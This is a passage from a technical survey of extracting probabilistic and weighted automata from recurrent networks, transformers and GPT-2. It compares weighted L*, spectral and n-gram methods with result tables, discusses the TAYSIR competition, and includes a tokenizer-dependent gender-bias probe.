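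If the program stops early, the PDFA is still within the tolerance on every prefix in the table. In most experiments, the program also ignored new prefixes whose last symbol had a probability below 1%. Networks rarely learn a probability of exactly zero, so impossible words could otherwise add many useless states. This cutoff can also exclude rare but important continuations.

### Why the smallest automaton is no longer unique

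Equality within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose the tolerance is 0.15 and the probability of the letter a is 0.4 after one prefix, 0.5 after another and 0.6 after a third. The first two probabilities count as equal, and so do the last two, but the first and third do not. The second prefix can therefore be grouped with either of the others. Both choices give two groups but can lead to different automata, and there is no basis in the network for choosing between them.

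A bad choice of groups can also produce more states than necessary. With a fourth prefix at 0.7, the groups {0.4, 0.5} and {0.6, 0.7} are enough. If the program puts 0.5 and 0.6 together first, 0.4 and 0.7 each need their own group. In general, finding the fewest groups is a colouring problem, like the one for prefix trees, in which rows that differ too much need different colours. Weiss and colleagues use a heuristic that starts with large groups and only splits them, so it does not guarantee a smallest PDFA.

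Even a perfect grouping may give a PDFA with more states than necessary. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) describes a model over the single symbol a whose probability of another a is always either 0.4 or 0.6. The order of these values is so irregular that infinitely many prefixes differ from one another by more than 0.15 after some continuation. Yet a one-state PDFA with a constant probability of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. Comparing the network's rows with each other can therefore miss the smallest PDFA close to the network.

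One remedy is to round the probabilities. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) introduced QuaNT, an algorithm that divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equal if each symbol's probabilities fall in the same interval. With κ = 3, for example, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 fall in the same interval. This relation is transitive, so the groups are unique again. Carrasco and colleagues proved that the resulting PDFA has the fewest states of any whose probabilities fall in the same intervals as the target's after every prefix. Its structure is unique, but its exact probabilities can vary within their intervals.

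But at κ = 3, 0.333 and 0.334 count as different because a boundary lies between them. A network whose outputs are close to such a boundary can produce meaningless states, as can one whose outputs are close to a badly chosen threshold t. Weiss and colleagues preferred a tolerance for this reason.

Solvers are another option for learners that ask queries, and *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) takes this route for weighted automata.

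### Rank instead of states

Spectral extraction finds a weighted automaton using linear algebra. It starts from the Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix p, a column for each suffix s, and the weight f(ps) in each cell. For the model with the hidden coin, the top left corner is:

| Prefix | ε | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.133 |
| a | 0.219 | 0.133 | 0.084 |
| aa | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

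No two rows are equal, but the third is 1.25 times the second minus 0.375 times the first. The same formula gives every later row from the two before it, so the infinite matrix has rank 2. By a classic theorem, the smallest weighted automaton for f has as many states as the rank of this matrix, which is the maximum number of linearly independent rows. The smallest DFA for a language instead has one state for each distinct row of the language's matrix.

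The extraction works on a finite part of the matrix:

1. Choose some prefixes and suffixes and run the network to fill in f(ps).
2. For each symbol σ, fill a second matrix with f(pσs).
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of rank r to the first one. This describes each prefix by r numbers.
4. For each symbol, compute the r × r matrix that best turns the numbers for p into those for pσ.

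The user has to choose r, because small irregularities in a network's probabilities usually give the matrix full rank. Ayache and colleagues applied this method to networks, treating them as black boxes. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono and colleagues (2019) added equivalence queries adapted from Weiss and colleagues' method for DFAs.

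A spectral automaton is hard to read even when r is small. Its weights can be negative, and so can the "probabilities" it gives to words. Its states also have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix B, replacing α with αB, each A with B⁻¹AB, and β with B⁻¹β can change the weights without changing the function. The minimal automaton is unique only up to such a change.

### How the two methods compared

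Weiss and colleagues tested both methods on LSTMs trained on ten datasets from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol. They also included n-grams, which predict each symbol from the previous n − 1. The n-grams used five million words sampled from the network. Each cell gives the word error rate, which is the share of positions where the surrogate and the network disagree on the most likely next symbol, followed by a score for how well the surrogate ranks the top five symbols (1 is perfect).

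| Dataset | Symbols | Weighted L* | Spectral | n-gram | States found by weighted L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 8.4%, 0.987 | 5.3%, 0.996 | 9.6%, 0.991 | 4,988 |
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 9.3%, 0.971 | 31.9%, 0.909 | 33.7%, 0.897 | 152 |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 8.0%, 0.972 | 26.3%, 0.893 | 27.8%, 0.894 | 962 |
| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 32.7%, 0.928 | 46.6%, 0.843 | 46.0%, 0.847 | 675 |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 30.1%, 0.829 | 45.3%, 0.727 | 9.9%, 0.968 | 4,999 |
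| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3%, 0.644 | 70.5%, 0.535 | 28.5%, 0.888 | 5,000 |
| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 62.6%, 0.642 | 80.1%, 0.472 | 44.1%, 0.812 | 4,996 |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 50.3%, 0.721 | 30.3%, 0.877 | 12.3%, 0.961 | 4,992 |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 65.1%, 0.593 | 84.5%, 0.400 | 34.8%, 0.845 | 4,987 |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 44.2%, 0.716 | 53.1%, 0.653 | 7.9%, 0.977 | 4,999 |

Weighted L* beat spectral extraction on eight of the ten networks by both measures. Its win on SPiCe 1 depended on the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 gave a single-state PDFA with an error rate of 37.6%, worse than the spectral method's. Reducing it to 0.05 gave the 152-state PDFA in the table.

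On six networks, however, n-grams were far better than both. An n-gram model is a PDFA whose states are the possible windows of recent symbols, so an automaton could imitate these networks quite well, but neither method found one that did. The PDFAs in the table are neither minimal nor readable. None had passed an equivalence query, and seven had reached the limit of 5,000 prefixes.

The results were very different when the training data came from a small PDFA. Weighted L* recovered the right structure for probabilistic versions of all seven Tomita grammars, in about a minute each. It also recovered three PDFAs with four, five and nine states that no n-gram can represent, because their predictions depend on the whole history. The spectral method had an error rate of at most 0.2% on these three, but its best scores came at ranks between 17 and 150. The n-grams got between 12% and 19% of the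 predictions wrong.

### TAYSIR's language models

TAYSIR, the extraction competition, also had a track with ten language models, of which nine were recurrent networks and one was a transformer. The training data came from SPiCe and from PAutomaC, a competition with randomly generated probabilistic automata. Spectral extraction was the baseline. According to Eyraud and colleagues' scores, the team EdiMuskardin came first on nine tasks and neuralchecker came first on the tenth.

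Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) report in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* that the neuralchecker team used QuaNT to extract PDFAs with 4 to 39 states from the recurrent networks and one with 218 states from the transformer. None of the PDFAs passed the team's PAC test, and running the extraction for hours made the results worse.

The competition measured something easier, so the small size of these PDFAs is less impressive than it looks next to the 5,000 states above. Surrogates were scored by the mean squared error between their probabilities for whole words and the network's. On the validation words for the two biological tasks, neuralchecker's typical error was below 10⁻¹⁹. A PDFA with five states could hardly match a network to 19 decimal places, so the network must have assigned tiny probabilities to nearly all these words. A model that always output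 0 would then have done about as well. Word error rate is a much better test of whether a surrogate predicts what the network will do next.

The baseline was hardest to beat on the transformer task, where the best entry's error was 72% of the baseline's. That figure was about 30% on the next hardest tasks and under 3% on the other seven.

### Transformers have no fixed-size state

At each position in a word, a transformer computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every position so far, and takes a weighted average of the value vectors at those positions. It has to keep a key and a value for every symbol, so its memory grows with the length of the word, whereas a recurrent network carries a hidden state of fixed size from one symbol to the next.

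In a recurrent network, the hidden state and the next symbol determine the next hidden state. A transformer's vector at the last position can't replace the hidden state, because together with the next symbol it doesn't always determine the next vector. Suppose a one-layer transformer ignores the order of the symbols and gives every position equal weight. Its average is half a and half b after both ab and aabb. After one more b, the share of a's is 1/3 in the first case and 2/5 in the second. A partition of these vectors may therefore have no consistent transitions, however fine it is.

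*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses a representation vector as a stand-in for the state and applies an extraction method designed for recurrent networks. The paper describes the resulting transitions as more of a "simulation" than a true depiction of how the transformer works. The extracted DFA can still reproduce the transformer's labels well.

In the example, remembering the number of symbols as well as the average would be enough. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to rewrite one layer of attention as a recurrent network that carries a running average and the total weight so far, and then proposes spectral extraction from that network. But the weights depend on the query at the last position, which changes when a new symbol arrives, so the sums have to be recomputed from the first symbol. A single layer without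 position information could keep separate sums for each possible last symbol, but this doesn't work in deeper layers, where the query depends on the whole prefix.

The proposal has not been tried on a real transformer. It needs a matrix with a row for every word up to some length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion words of length two.

Black-box methods avoid the problem. In TAYSIR's classification track, Mayr and colleagues used 129 membership queries to extract a two-state DFA from a small transformer, and the DFA made no errors on the test set. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies an L*-style method to transformers trained on regular languages. A Moore machine is a DFA with an output at every state, which suits networks that give an answer after each symbol. The paper uses the extracted machines to study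 what transformers learn from positive examples alone.

In principle, a PDFA can reproduce some language models exactly. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that a fragment of first-order logic can simulate every language model in an idealised class of transformers. First-order formulas over words define only regular languages, so each of these models has an equivalent PDFA, though it may be extremely large. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) shows that adding probabilities can break equivalences that hold without them, so theorems about transformers that accept or reject words don't always apply to language models.

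### Large language models, one small part at a time

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) restricts a large language model and then extracts a PDFA from the restricted model. A guiding automaton specifies which symbols may come next, and the program sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed symbols. The learner skips continuations that have become impossible. Nobody in this literature has extracted an automaton for everything a large language model does.

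They tried this on GPT-2, a model from 2019 that is small by current standards. In one experiment, the guide restricted it to writing numbers between 0 and 1, digit by digit. They drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and from the PDFA, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two distributions (p-values from 0.49 to 0.86). They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits. The distributions still matched when the numbers were sorted into ten bins, but clearly differed with twenty. Each added symbol means another arrow to learn from every state, and the 994 tokens are only about 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000.

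*PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) adapts L# to models that give only the probability of a whole string, working out next-symbol probabilities from the string probabilities. The paper reports low errors with relatively few states on trained networks.

Carrasco and colleagues also used extraction to look for bias. The guide let GPT-2 complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the program kept the two likeliest. The results depended on whether the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, put a space before each word:

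| Start of the sentence | With a space | Without a space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

With a space, engineering is among the top two fields only for the man, and without the space, only for the woman. Two people who each extracted just one of these automata could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same network.
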